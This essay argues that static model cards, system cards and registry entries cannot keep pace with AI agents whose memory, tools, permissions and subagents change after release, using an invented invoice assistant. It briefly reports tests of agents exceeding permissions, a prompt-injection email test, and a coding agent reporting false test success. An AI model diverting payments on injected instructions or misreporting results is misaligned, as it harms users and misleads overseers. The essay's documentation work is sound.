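# Why agents with memory, tools and spawned subagents resist static documentation

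## What an agent is made of, and the documents that describe it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by acting through other software. It can read files, run commands, send messages or move money, and a person may approve each step or see only the result. The companies that build AI systems describe them in model cards, system cards and registry entries. These documents are static, meaning that each describes a system as it stood at a stated date or version and does not change when the system does. Agents do change after that date. An agent writes notes that affect what it does later. Its owner connects a new tool or raises a spending limit. The agent may start other agents during a job and give them part of the work, and its maker may revise its instructions. A buyer, auditor or regulator who reads the document later has to work out how much of it is still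 accurate.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set four entry conditions instead of choosing among the rival definitions. A product had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user, work towards a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. The ability to change things makes documentation more important. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its answer, while an agent can cause harm directly.

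### How an agent works

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and turn input text into output text. Ordinary use does not change the weights. A model cannot open a mailbox by itself. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and runs the model in a loop. A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the values it needs. For instance, "send email" needs an address and a text. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

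A hypothetical invoice assistant works in a small firm's accounts department. It reads a mailbox and a ledger, sends email, and may pay invoices of up to $500 without approval. Its maker could have used an existing harness instead of writing one. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit that other companies can use to build Claude Code's loop into their own applications.

One Monday a clerk tells the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices. That message opens a turn, which lasts until the assistant replies. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent that handles invoices would go through much the same ones:

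1. The harness assembles a request to the model. It contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do, any standing instructions from the user, some facts about the working environment and, at the end, the clerk's message.
2. The model produces output, which is either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it is a request to list the new mail.
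3. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the request. The model's next input is everything it had before plus the text of three emails with invoices attached.
4. The harness queries the model again, and the cycle repeats. The model requests the ledger entry for the first supplier, then a payment of $312. The harness checks the amount against the limit and makes the payment.
5. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the clerk and no further tool request. Two invoices are paid; the remaining one is for $1,940 and needs a person's approval.

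Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each new turn starts with the history of the conversation so far. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so once the history passes a certain threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that.

The parts of the request come from different places and are created at different times. The table below shows this for Codex, based on Bolin's account. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to a model.

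| Part | Where it comes from | When it takes its form |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer | Release of the model |
| General instructions | The Codex software, unless the user's configuration file supplies others | Release of the software, or set-up |
| Built-in tools, such as running commands | The Codex software and OpenAI's servers | Release |
| Outside tools | MCP servers that the user connects | Set-up; a server can change its list of tools in mid-conversation |
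| Description of permissions | A template in the software, filled in from current settings | Start of the conversation, and again whenever the settings change |
| Standing instructions and environment | The user's files and computer | Start of the conversation, with updates if the working folder changes |
| Messages and tool results | The user, the model and whatever the tools reach | During the turn |

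On release day, a developer can describe the weights, the default instructions and the built-in tools exactly. It can describe how the other parts work, but not what they will contain. Codex, for example, is well documented, but its sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can access, covers only the command tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Even an accurate description of the sandbox therefore doesn't cover a payment tool that a user connects a week after release.

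Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and reads in a later one, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a simple version. Every session starts without the earlier conversation, but the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a file in which Claude has saved things it learned, such as the user's preferences. If the invoice assistant notes on Monday that a supplier always bills twice by mistake, Tuesday's session begins with that note in the request.

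A subagent is a separate model session that an agent starts to handle part of its task. In Claude Code, a subagent has its own context window and normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent gets back a summary of the work, not the individual tool calls. The invoice assistant might start one subagent per supplier at the end of the month, but the clerk would still talk to a single assistant.

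An agent's abilities also differ from its permissions, meaning what it is allowed to do. Claude Code users can switch between permission modes with a keystroke. In one mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In another, a second model (a classifier) reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The agent's model and software are the same in both modes.

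### Model cards, system cards and registry entries

A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. At the time, developers released models with little information about where they failed, and the failures surfaced only after people had encountered them in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, which run from the model's version and intended use, through test results for different groups of people, to ethical considerations and caveats. The developer writes the card and releases it with the model. It was intended for engineers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt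 one, policymakers, and people whom a model's output affects.

One of the two example cards that Mitchell and colleagues wrote describes a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so they concluded that developers should update the card with every new release. This rule is sensible for a classifier, because the same comment gets the same score until somebody trains and releases another version. The format spread widely. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the US Census Bureau both offer tools for producing cards, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them.

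System cards are longer. A developer usually publishes one at release to describe a model or product, its safeguards and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards, so a document about the weights alone would not distinguish them. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, before deployment and by default on the final versions of the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, compared an earlier card with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how open and checkable the reporting was. Anthropic (2026) also condenses each card into a short summary. The names "model card" and "system card" overlap in practice. One of Anthropic's developer pages has a list headed "Model cards"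 in which most entries are titled "System Card".

Developers sometimes revise a system card after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month. OpenAI corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test, clarified what its alignment evaluations could show, and added appendices, including one on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. This is better than leaving errors in place, but someone at OpenAI had to decide to write each revision, and a customer connecting a new tool to an agent does not trigger one.

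A registry entry is a record made up of named fields that lets people or software find an agent or tool server and read its declared properties. Whoever publishes the agent usually supplies the entry when listing it. Outside researchers also compile such records. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents in their index, using public material as of 31 December 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. They did not test the agents. Their index takes much the same form as a registry, but it is meant more for human readers than for software queries.

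Model cards and system cards also describe a system without controlling what it does. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) argues for a different kind of document because existing cards report how people trained and tested a system but do not lay down what it must or must not do in a particular deployment. The $500 limit on the invoice assistant's card is separate from the $500 limit in its settings, so someone can change the setting and leave the card as it was.

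Systems that change were hard to document before the current agents existed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a "living document" for systems that their makers keep updating after deployment. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) The paper gave three reasons why writing a new model card for each update would fall short. First, successive updates can undo earlier work to reduce harm, and separate cards do not make anyone reflect on that. Second, a model card does not record why the designers chose their method or what evidence would change their minds. Third, a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

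A reward report has six sections, and most of what is new about it is in the last. In that section, the designers commit to a timetable for revisiting the report, name the events that would require an earlier revision, such as a safety measure crossing a set threshold, and log what changed and why. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 to learn from its users' feedback, the questions included how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline. A follow-up paper, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), argued that the same approach suits many systems built without reinforcement learning.

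Gilbert and colleagues saw that a chatbot with fixed weights might still need a document that changes, because its effects on the world change. Within the system, though, they mainly considered changes made by its designers, through retraining or a new objective, and they left the designers to keep the report current. With the invoice assistant, the clerk, the operator of a connected tool server and the assistant itself can also change the system, and the designer may not find out.

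### The invoice assistant's card

Suppose the assistant's maker publishes a card on the day it delivers the product, using a five-line version of Mitchell and colleagues' format. Both the assistant and the figures are invented.

- System: invoice assistant, version 1.0, 1 September 2026; a general-purpose language model in a licensed harness, with instructions version 1.0, an empty memory and no subagents.
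- Intended use: supplier invoices for one firm's accounts department; not payroll or tax.
- Tools and permissions: reads the accounts mailbox and the ledger; sends email; pays invoices of up to $500 without approval, and larger ones after a member of staff approves.
- Tests: on 500 past invoices, matched 490 to the correct ledger entry and paid none twice.
- Limits: not tested on invoices in languages other than English, or on emails written to deceive it.

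On 1 September every line is accurate. The fourth line depends on the first and third, because the assistant that scored 490 out of 500 for the maker had those instructions and tools, no stored notes and no subagents.

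## What cards and registry entries record about agents now

The invoice assistant's card lists its tools and permissions and notes that its memory is empty and it has no subagents. Few published documents on real agents cover all of this. Developers tend to report most about the model, and registries are mainly meant to help software find and connect to agents. When outside researchers tried to fill in the same form for 30 products, they often could not find the information.

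### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues' index form has 45 fields. Four record why a product qualified for the index, such as its search volume or the company's valuation. The other 41 cover the product, the company, the technical design, the degree of human control, how the agent interacts with other software and websites, and safety. One field covers the agent's memory architecture. Another covers which actions need the user's approval, whether the user approves once or every time, and whether the user can revoke that approval. No field covers subagents or the instructions that the harness sends to the model.

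The index's entry for Claude Code has every field filled in. The memory field contains only "Hierarchical markdown memory", which means text files arranged in levels. The model field lists any Claude model, because the user can choose and the default depends on the subscription. Claude Code needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. The entry places it at levels 1 to 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user directs the work at level 1 and only watches at level 5. The range is wide because an auto-approve mode lets the agent take several steps without asking. The entry describes the product well, but it doesn't record which model and mode a particular company uses or what its memory files contain, so a reader would have to ask that company.

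Seven of the paper's authors filled in the fields. Each took certain categories of field across all the products, which kept the standard consistent. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 search the web to find errors in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand. Where a platform lets customers build their own agents, they described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. Of the companies contacted, 23% replied in some form, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

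The annotators found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. For the eight safety fields, the figure was 135 of 240, or 56%. These fields cover guardrails, sandboxing, the risks tested for, internal and outside tests, benchmark results, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The overall figure is lower partly because the form includes easy items such as the developer's name, the website and the price. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 69 of 104, followed by browser agents at 24 of 40 and chat products at 42 of 96. An empty field means only that the annotators found nothing public, since they used a separate label when they could confirm that something did not exist. A company with empty fields may have run thorough tests without publishing the results, but a buyer can't tell it from a company that ran none.

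Staufer and colleagues credited only four products with a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. For Claude Code's safety evaluations, the AI Agent Index cites sections of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model, and the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two products with a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and nine of those 13 had no published safety evaluation of the agent.

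Users can't always make up for this by watching the agent. Twelve of the 30 products offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a request limit. This field covers activity and usage statistics, so some of the twelve may still show the agent's actions, which the index covers separately. Ten products show detailed records of an agent's individual steps, and another six show summarised reasoning. For many enterprise agents, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

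The index is also a static document, and it has already been revised. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the index on 20 February 2026, reported 198 empty fields and five agents with publicly known security incidents or concerns. After the May revision, the numbers were 227 and eight. Both versions describe the products as of 31 December 2025, so the differences presumably come from corrections to the records rather than from anything the agents did later.

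### System cards in 2026

The appendix on dots, which OpenAI added to the GPT-6 Astra card on 29 September, describes an agent as well as a model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It uses tools the customer connects, handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message or Slack, and often gives part of a job to subagents. A time budget setting guides how long it works.

OpenAI ran the same model in two harnesses, the one for Codex and the one for dots, and reported where the results differed. One set of tests simulated office work in cases OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. The rate of severely misaligned behaviour, meaning serious actions against what the user or developer wanted, was 0.84% in the dots harness and slightly higher in the Codex harness. The harnesses also had different confirmation policies (instructions on when the agent must ask the user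 before acting), and the dots harness gave those instructions higher priority. The test therefore can't show how much of the small difference came from the software and how much from the instructions.

OpenAI also revised the confirmation policy during testing, after human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. It then retested some of the scenarios. The appendix describes the policy's purpose and some of its effects but does not reproduce its text. A customer can learn that the instructions matter and that OpenAI changed them, but cannot check later whether they have changed again.

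The appendix reports an experiment on permissions in which OpenAI gave dots 49 tasks and changed something partway through each one, for instance by withdrawing a permission or narrowing what the user had authorised. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. In the other four, the intended limits were somewhat ambiguous.

In a second, harder experiment, each dot received a first task, then five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same environment. Its authorisation often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer the changes from business records and earlier decisions. No run ended in a severe breach. But moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten, an increase that a single score from a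 short test would have missed.

OpenAI also tested the email connection. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks written to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. No attack succeeded. The invoice assistant's maker lacked this kind of evidence, since its card lists deceptive emails as untested. OpenAI's result applies only to the tools, instructions and safeguards it had in place at the time, and a customer can connect other tools.

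The appendix has less on memory and subagents. It describes dots as persistent but does not specify what they store between tasks, where, or for how long. It mentions subagents as a normal part of how dots work, but none of the tests it reports isolates what the subagents do.

Other parts of the card show that the tested system can differ from the product. OpenAI ran its tests on difficult and potentially harmful requests without the product's safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves. It also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch. So two cards can correctly report different scores for a model of the same name.

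Anthropic's cards give some evidence of how instructions affect a model's behavior. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, that the model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from claude.ai, its chat service, than through the programming interface without one. A system prompt holds the harness's general instructions, and other companies that build products on the programming interface write their own. If the invoice assistant used this model, its maker couldn't assume that the better result applied.

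The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and Anthropic published a change log correcting it two days later. Most of the changes were small, such as figures that named Mythos instead of Fable, but one revised the description of a set of safeguards, which had covered their initial version. The same card reports that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed some regressions, where the new model did worse than an earlier one. Because the fix was in the prompt, a customer using the same weights with a different prompt would not have received it.

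### What registry entries contain

Registry entries are much shorter than system cards, and software reads them more often than people do. Their formats are versioned and field names can change, so the descriptions here apply to the formats as of 2025.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. An agent that supports it publishes an A2A agent card, a small file at a standard location on its web host. The card's fields include the agent's name, description, version, provider and web address, the forms of input and output it accepts, the ways a caller can prove its identity, and a list of skills. For the invoice assistant, the skills might be "match invoices" and "pay suppliers". Another company's agent could learn from the authentication fields what kind of credential to present, but not whether the assistant may pay $500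 or $5,000 without approval. The maker could put that limit in the free-text description, but other software could not count on finding it there.

Part of this is deliberate. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five designs and noted that A2A lets agents cooperate without sharing their internal state. An agent's memory, its prompts and any subagents it starts all count as internal. Keeping them private protects trade secrets, keeps the standard simple and suits a caller who only wants an invoice processed, but it is less helpful to an auditor. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index support A2A, and all six are enterprise platforms.

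An entry in the MCP registry describes a tool server, not an agent. According to Singh and colleagues, a publisher logs in with a GitHub account and submits a versioned file, called mcp.json at the time. To use a name based on a company's web domain, the publisher must also prove control of the domain by adding a record to its settings. The registry holds only the description. The server's code is stored in public package stores such as npm or Docker Hub, and the registry does not scan it. Applications copy the entries and serve their own users from the copies.

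These checks give good evidence of who published an entry, but much less evidence of what the server's tools do on a particular day. The entry doesn't record which agents have connected to the server or what those agents may do with it. If the accounts department connects a payment server to the invoice assistant, the server's registry entry doesn't change.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is closer to a staff directory. Singh and colleagues describe it as a managed service that a company uses to track its agents over their lifetime and enforce policies on them, including conditional access, which allows or refuses access depending on the circumstances. If the firm had registered the invoice assistant there, an administrator could change a rule to alter what the assistant could reach in systems that rely on the directory, whereas editing its A2A agent card would change only what other software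 reads about it. An identity directory can therefore be good evidence of what an agent can access, even when it records little about how the agent works inside.

The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, another of the five, uses a record format that lists an agent's skills separately from the constraints on using them, such as the models, tools and data sources it depends on and its limits on cost. The service computes a short code from the content of each record and stores the record under that code. Any edit produces a different code, so two people can confirm that they are reading the same version, and nobody can alter a description unnoticed. The code doesn't help when the agent changes and nobody publishes a new record.

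### Expiry times in AgentFacts

AgentFacts, a format from Project NANDA, instead puts an expiry time on everything a registry holds. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, designed it for a future with billions of agents that may move between servers within seconds. They argue that the internet's naming system updates too slowly for that and can show only who owns a domain, not what an agent can do. Their paper shares several authors with the one by Singh and colleagues, so the comparison between the five designs does not come from a neutral party.

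To look up an agent, a client (the program that wants to reach the agent) sends the agent's name to an index and gets back a very small signed record containing links. One link leads to the AgentFacts document on the agent's own site. Another leads to a copy on a third party's server, which the client can use to keep the agent's operator from learning who asked. The client checks the document's signatures and then chooses one of the agent's addresses listed there.

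Each layer has a time to live (TTL), which is how long a client may use a copy before it must fetch a new one. In the paper's example, the index record lasts an hour. The AgentFacts document has its own TTL for capabilities and evaluations, although the full example in the appendix omits it. Stable addresses expire after one to six hours, rotating addresses after 5 to 15 minutes, and addresses that a routing service hands out on request after 30 to 60 seconds. Raskar and colleagues point out that an A2A agent card has no TTL field.

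The signatures use a web standard called Verifiable Credentials. An issuer, such as an employer or a certification body, signs a statement about the agent, and the client can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it. A valid signature doesn't make the statement true. In the paper's example, Salesforce both provides a translation agent and issues its certificate, so a client would still have to decide how far to trust Salesforce on its own product. Issuers can withdraw a statement by adding it to a revocation list, which clients check before relying on the statement. The goal is for withdrawals to take effect in less than a second, but the paper reports no measurements and leaves formal revocation procedures to future work.

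The expiry times are an improvement for anyone who needs a working address, but an up-to-date address doesn't mean the permissions are up to date. The translation agent in the example has a certificate dated 15 March 2025 that is valid for a year, and its last audit was on 1 April 2025. A client could hold an address less than a minute old and a certificate eleven months old. The document also doesn't list what the agent itself is allowed to access. Its "required scopes", such as permission to request real-time translation, are what a caller needs to use the agent.

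Suppose the invoice assistant had an AgentFacts document and its owner raised the payment limit from $500 to $5,000. An hour later, a client could fetch the document, find every signature valid and every address current, and still not learn about the new limit. If an issuer revoked the assistant's certificate, careful clients would stop dealing with the assistant, but it would keep its access to the firm's ledger until someone removed that access in the ledger itself.

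Part of the difficulty is deciding who keeps the document current. Raskar and colleagues list as open questions who should set the expiry times (TTLs) and whether agents may update their own entries. A short TTL makes clients fetch the document more often but does not make anyone revise it, so a client may receive the same outdated statement every five minutes.

A second format, AgentFacts, comes closer to recording permissions. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025), whose author also co-wrote the NANDA paper, proposes ten categories of information with separate expiry times, so that performance figures can expire sooner than compliance certificates. One category, "dynamic permissions", covers the agent's current access, its limits and when it ends. Another is a bill of materials, an inventory of the components the agent depends on. The company that deploys the agent can add its own layers, including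 behavioural guidelines.

Grogan proposes what an agent's record should contain and illustrates it with an invented financial firm that hires an outside agent to prepare quarterly reports. The agent begins with permission to read historical data. Near the deadline it gains permission to write to certain official templates, subject to human review, and after the report is submitted it returns to its original permissions. An audit trail records who authorised each change and why. Such a record would have shown the invoice assistant's new limit if the assistant's firm had connected it to the system where the manager changed the setting.

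### Different documents called "agent card"

People use the name "agent card" for several documents with different authors and readers, which causes confusion. The A2A agent card is the file that an agent's operator publishes for other software. Staufer and colleagues also use the name for the records in their index, which are descriptions researchers compiled from public sources. A company could publish a complete A2A agent card and still have mostly empty safety fields in the index.

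Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, use "agent card" in another sense, for a "nutrition label" that a company would keep for each of its own agents. Both work at Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance. They surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance and interviewed ten practitioners at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Some of those companies had thousands of agents, many made by employees without technical training, and nobody had a full list. Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory first. Agent cards would then give the details of each agent.

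The proposed card would list the agent's owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, abilities, expected behaviour and level of autonomy. It would also list "interacting entities" (the tools and other agents it deals with) and give evidence of least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. Least privilege was included because in many companies an agent runs with the access rights of the employee who made it. A healthcare practitioner described how a colleague without permission to see patients' records could see them by using an agent made by someone with permission. A card that accurately described the model would not reveal this problem.

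Elsayed and Jones want governance software to generate these cards automatically, using permissions and design details from the platforms where the agents run and results from continuous tests. This would address the main weakness of a card that somebody writes once. It is also the sort of product their employer might sell. They present only a preliminary prototype, for a security monitoring agent, and report no test of whether it stays accurate. Their survey gives limited support to the card itself. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated safeguards that automatically block an agent as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails, but the demand for cards comes from the ten interviews.

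*AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) presents a "semantic Agent Card" for health agents, with a formal vocabulary that lets software search and check the card's contents. The card distinguishes between a model's role in the agent, its specification and the particular deployment that ran, which a reader of an ordinary model card might easily confuse. It also covers memory, tool use and human review.

Li and Tao then used the scheme to assess 279 publications on health agents. Reporting on how the agent was built and run, including its memory and tools, was incomplete in 84.6% of them, while reporting on evaluation was incomplete in 25.8%. GPT-5.1 did the scoring, with automatic checks on the evidence it cited, and nearly all the papers came from two existing reviews, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap is large. The papers' authors were writing for other scientists and mostly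 had no product secrets to protect, as a company might, yet they too reported the test results far more fully than the system that produced them.

The table below compares what the main documents have a place to record, though any given entry may be blank in practice. A dash means the format or account described above has no specific entry for that item.

| Document | Memory | Permissions | Subagents | Prompts |
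|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index record (Staufer and colleagues) | Type of memory, not its contents | Actions that need approval; sandboxing | — | — |
| System card appendix on dots (OpenAI) | Persistence, but not what a dot stores | Tests in which permissions change during a task | Mentioned as part of normal operation | Purpose of the confirmation policy, not its text |
| A2A agent card | — | What a caller needs in order to connect | — | — |
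| MCP registry entry | — | — (describes a tool server) | — | — |
| Entra Agent ID (Singh and colleagues) | — | Access policies that the directory enforces | — | — |
| NANDA's AgentFacts (Raskar and colleagues) | — | What a caller needs in order to connect | — | — |
| Grogan's AgentFacts (Grogan) | — | Current access, its limits and its end date | — | Behavioural guidelines that the deploying company adds |
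| Proposed "nutrition label" (Elsayed and Jones) | — | Evidence of least privilege | Other agents it deals with | Expected behaviour, not the instructions |

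## The argument that a fixed document cannot describe an agent

Some of the blanks in these documents exist because a company did not publish something, and others because the format has no place for it. A developer that published everything in a perfect format would still face another difficulty, which is that the agent keeps changing. The argument that a static document cannot cope with this has four premises:

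1. What an agent does depends on its model and on its state while running, which includes its memory, tools, permissions, subagents and instructions.
2. That state changes after the document comes out.
3. The agent itself, its user or a third party makes some of the changes, so the publisher cannot know them in advance.
4. Readers rely on the document to judge the agent in front of them.

A document can therefore be accurate when written and still mislead a later reader. It need not mislead, because a change in the agent may be too small to matter or irrelevant to what the reader wants to know.

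*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* contains an early form of the argument. It says model cards rest on the assumption that one measurement of a model's performance supports general conclusions about a system. The paper accepts that this may be fair for some automated systems, but argues that it is not for BlenderBot 3, where several models and safety filters jointly produced each reply. The argument about agents adds premise 3.

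A formula from Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, makes premises 1 and 2 more exact for memory:

M<sub>t+1</sub> = U(M<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>; θ)

Here M<sub>t</sub> is the agent's memory at session t, H<sub>t</sub> is the dialogue in that session, U is the procedure that writes the new memory, and θ stands for the procedure's settings, including its model and prompts. On release day the invoice assistant's maker knows U, θ and the empty starting memory, but not H, because nobody has written the emails yet. After 60 sessions the memory depends on all 60 dialogues, so the maker can describe the procedure exactly at release but cannot state what the memory will then contain.

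The effect can be large and beneficial. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights an external memory of outcomes and corrections. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline that looked things up in an unchanging store. The memory also led to success on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. A card reporting the first day's score would have understated what the agent could do a few weeks later.

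Two papers support premise 3. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, argues that an AI's objectives come from a mixture of training, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes. The security analysis in *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) assumes that different parties may supply an agent's model, framework and tools. But a maker who can't know something in advance may still be able to find it out later. For example, the invoice assistant's maker could have the software notify them whenever a customer changes the payment limit.

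Premise 4 is about readers, and it is the easiest to weaken. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted agent cards partly so that users could tell which agents to trust, which is the kind of reliance the argument depends on. But someone who knows that a card describes the agent as it was on 1 September, and who looks up the current payment limit elsewhere, is not misled. A prominent date and a list of what customers can change would weaken the premise considerably.

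### Four gaps with different remedies

A reader who cannot find a fact in a document may be facing any of four problems, and people who complain about agent documentation often treat them as one.

Sometimes the developer has the information but has not disclosed it. For instance, OpenAI's appendix on dots leaves out the text of the confirmation policy. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes published system cards for giving minimal or no information about where training data came from and how developers cleaned it. An official filing can also reveal little. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* cites two scholars who read part of the Chinese company Weibo's official filing on its "hot search" algorithm and concluded that an outsider could have guessed the contents. The remedy is for developers to publish the information, either by choice or because a law or a large customer requires it.

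In other cases the schema, the format's fixed list of fields, has no field for the fact, so a developer who wants to disclose it needs a better format. The A2A agent card, for example, has no field for a payment limit. *Blueprints of Trust* finds that most system cards focus on the model and omit the components around it, such as access controls, isolation and logging. Dutta and Moharir checked three existing kinds of bill of materials against 16 things a reviewer might want to know about an agent, and none scored above 2. They chose the 16 items themselves and their own format scored 14, so the comparison favors it, but the existing formats do lack most of those fields.

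A value can also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a case from pyflow, a tool for analysing program code, whose instruction file for coding agents listed a test command for a folder that no longer existed. An agent ran the command and no tests ran, but the way the agent had filtered the output produced a success code. Correcting the entry fixes this kind of error, and software can find many of them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) records 118 failures by coding agents over six weeks and classes 40.7% as documentation drift. Single review passes by a language model had missed about half the drift. In a replay of one drift case, the error recurred in every unguarded run, while an automatic check before each change to the code stopped it every time. This result comes from one scenario in one person's project, but it suggests that checks work better than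 reminders.

Finally, the value may not have existed when the developer wrote the document. The invoice assistant writes a note in October about a supplier that bills twice, and on 30 November it starts a subagent that runs for four minutes. A card dated 1 September could not have described either one, even with a disclosure law, extra fields or automatic checks.

The line between an outdated value and one that did not yet exist is not perfectly sharp. If a manager raises the payment limit to $5,000 in October, that figure did not exist in September either. But the card already had an entry for the limit, so the publisher knew what to watch and can reissue the card the same afternoon. Nobody knew that there would be a note about double billing, and the subagent will have finished before anyone could publish a revision. Only this last gap resists documentation in principle. Adding a field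 for the contents of memory to the A2A agent card would fix another gap but expose this one, because the correct entry on release day would be "none".

### Two copies of the invoice assistant

Suppose the maker delivers two copies of the assistant on 1 September, with the same card. One goes to a building firm and the other to a group of dental clinics. By 1 December they differ as follows (all the details are invented):

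| | Building firm | Dental clinics | Gap in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit without approval | $5,000 since October | $200 since September | Out of date |
| Instructions | Version 1.1, which the maker is trying out unannounced | Version 1.0 | Not disclosed |
| How long notes last | Until someone deletes them | 30 days | No field |
| Stored notes | 140, including one to pay the timber merchant on the day its invoice arrives | 6, all about invoices in Spanish | Did not exist |
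| Subagents | One per supplier at the end of each month | None | Did not exist at the building firm |

Both firms now receive an invoice for $1,940. An auditor relying on the card would expect both assistants to ask for approval, but only the clinics' assistant would. If the invoice were for $300, the auditor would expect both to pay without asking, but only the building firm's assistant would.

Other lines of the card are still accurate. The intended use is still supplier invoices. The score of 490 out of 500 remains true as a record of a test in September, but both copies now differ from the system the maker tested, and readers can't tell from the card which would score higher today. The warning that nobody had tested invoices in other languages is still correct, and it matters more now because the clinics receive invoices in Spanish.

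The maker and the employers could close three of the five gaps with ordinary effort. The maker could announce version 1.1 and add a line on how long notes last, and each employer could keep its own copy of the card with its own payment limit. The gaps about the notes and the subagents would remain, but the card could still mention that the assistant writes notes about suppliers and may start subagents, so the auditor would at least know what to ask for.

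Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how much an agent's notes alone change it, in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran fifty agents on one model in a simulated social network. Each agent had a fixed persona, set by its prompt, and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers saved copies of the agents at intervals, swapped memories between the copies and gave them personality tests. An agent with another's memory moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's results, slightly farther than when it received the donor's persona instead. In a running simulation, an agent restarted with another's memory and conversation history behaved like that other agent from its next turn.

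This is good evidence that memory can matter as much as a prompt. But all twenty pairs used the same agent, which had a strongly authoritarian persona, in the same simulated world and with the same model. Notes about timber merchants and Spanish invoices would presumably affect personality less, though a single note can still change who gets paid.

It is also unclear what entity the card describes. Arbel and colleagues ask whether identical copies of an AI, each with its own task and memory, are one agent or many. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) starts from the reverse case, in which an owner moves an agent to a new server, replaces its model and still regards it as the same agent because its identity, memory and code have carried over. On that view, the two assistants have been separate agents for some time, and either could get a new model without becoming a different agent.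 A card tied to a product's version number tracks neither the assistants' divergence nor a change of model in one of them.

### Objections

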